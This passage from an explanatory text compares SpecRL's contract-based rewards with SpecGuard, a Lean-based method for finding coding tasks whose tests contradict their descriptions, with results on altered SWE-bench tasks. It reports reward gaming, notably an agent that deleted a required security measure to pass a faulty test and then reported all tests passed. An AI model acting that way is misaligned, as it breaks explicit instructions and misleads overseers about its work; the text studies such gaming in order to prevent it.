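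The larger problem is that SpecRL compares the contract with the program, not with what the program was meant to do. Suppose a program that should sort a list is just `return []`. The contract "the output is always empty" describes it perfectly and rejects every other output, so it earns the full reward. A complete contract for a buggy program describes the bug. SpecRL's reward makes sense when people trust the program and want to document it, but it would offer no protection if the same model wrote both the program and the contract.

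### Finding broken tasks in advance

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, start from the task description instead and look for coding tasks whose tests contradict it, so that no program can satisfy both. Such tasks encourage gaming. In one of their examples, an agent deleted a security measure that the task had told it to keep, because a faulty test wouldn't pass otherwise, and then reported that all tests passed.

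SpecGuard checks a task in three steps before any coding agent sees it.

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a working model of the intended behaviour in Lean.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third agent connects the two, and Lean checks whether the model of the intended behaviour fails a test.

If the first agent's model fails a test, Lean produces a proof of the conflict that anyone can check. The tests need to be hidden from the first agent, which might otherwise copy the faulty requirement into its model.

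Biyani and Dvijotham changed the tests for 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench to contradict the task descriptions. The table compares SpecGuard with a majority vote of five direct judgments, both using GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of conflicts the judges found is 100% minus the share they missed.

| | Conflicts found | Broken tasks declared fine | No verdict | False alarms on intact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
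| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Majority of five judgments | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

When SpecGuard couldn't find the conflict in a broken task, it usually withheld a verdict, while the judges declared the task fine. This gave it an advantage even though it didn't find more conflicts than they did. It also produced a formal proof for 51.1% of the broken tasks. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts.

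Someone preparing training data could discard every task without a clean verdict. That would remove about 92% of the broken tasks, but also about 24% of the good ones. Losing that many good tasks would be acceptable for a large collection but would hurt a set as small as Tan's.

The proofs are reliable only if the formal translations are faithful to the task. In a manual audit of 60 translations, 52 were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard found 9, marked 1 task as fine and was inconclusive on the other 12. It also treats the task description as correct, so it can't help when the description is wrong. Nobody has trained a model on tasks screened by SpecGuard, so its effect on gaming is unknown.

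SpecGuard would also miss the fault in the cowbell exercise's contract, which requires a non-negative answer. The right answer isn't negative, so the contract doesn't contradict the description, but it also accepts many wrong answers. A contract that promises 1 equals 2 has the opposite fault, because no answer can satisfy it.

The two tools could make up for each other's weaknesses. SpecGuard's first step produces a model of the intended behaviour that doesn't depend on the program or the tests. SpecRL's method could then run that model, change its outputs, and check whether the contract accepts the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues' software did something similar when it caught the faulty contract for rotated lists. In the cowbell exercise, the contract would accept every wrong number that wasn't negative, so the exercise would be excluded from training. This check would still depend on a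 language model interpreting the description correctly. If the language model misread it, the check could accept a weak contract or reject a good one.
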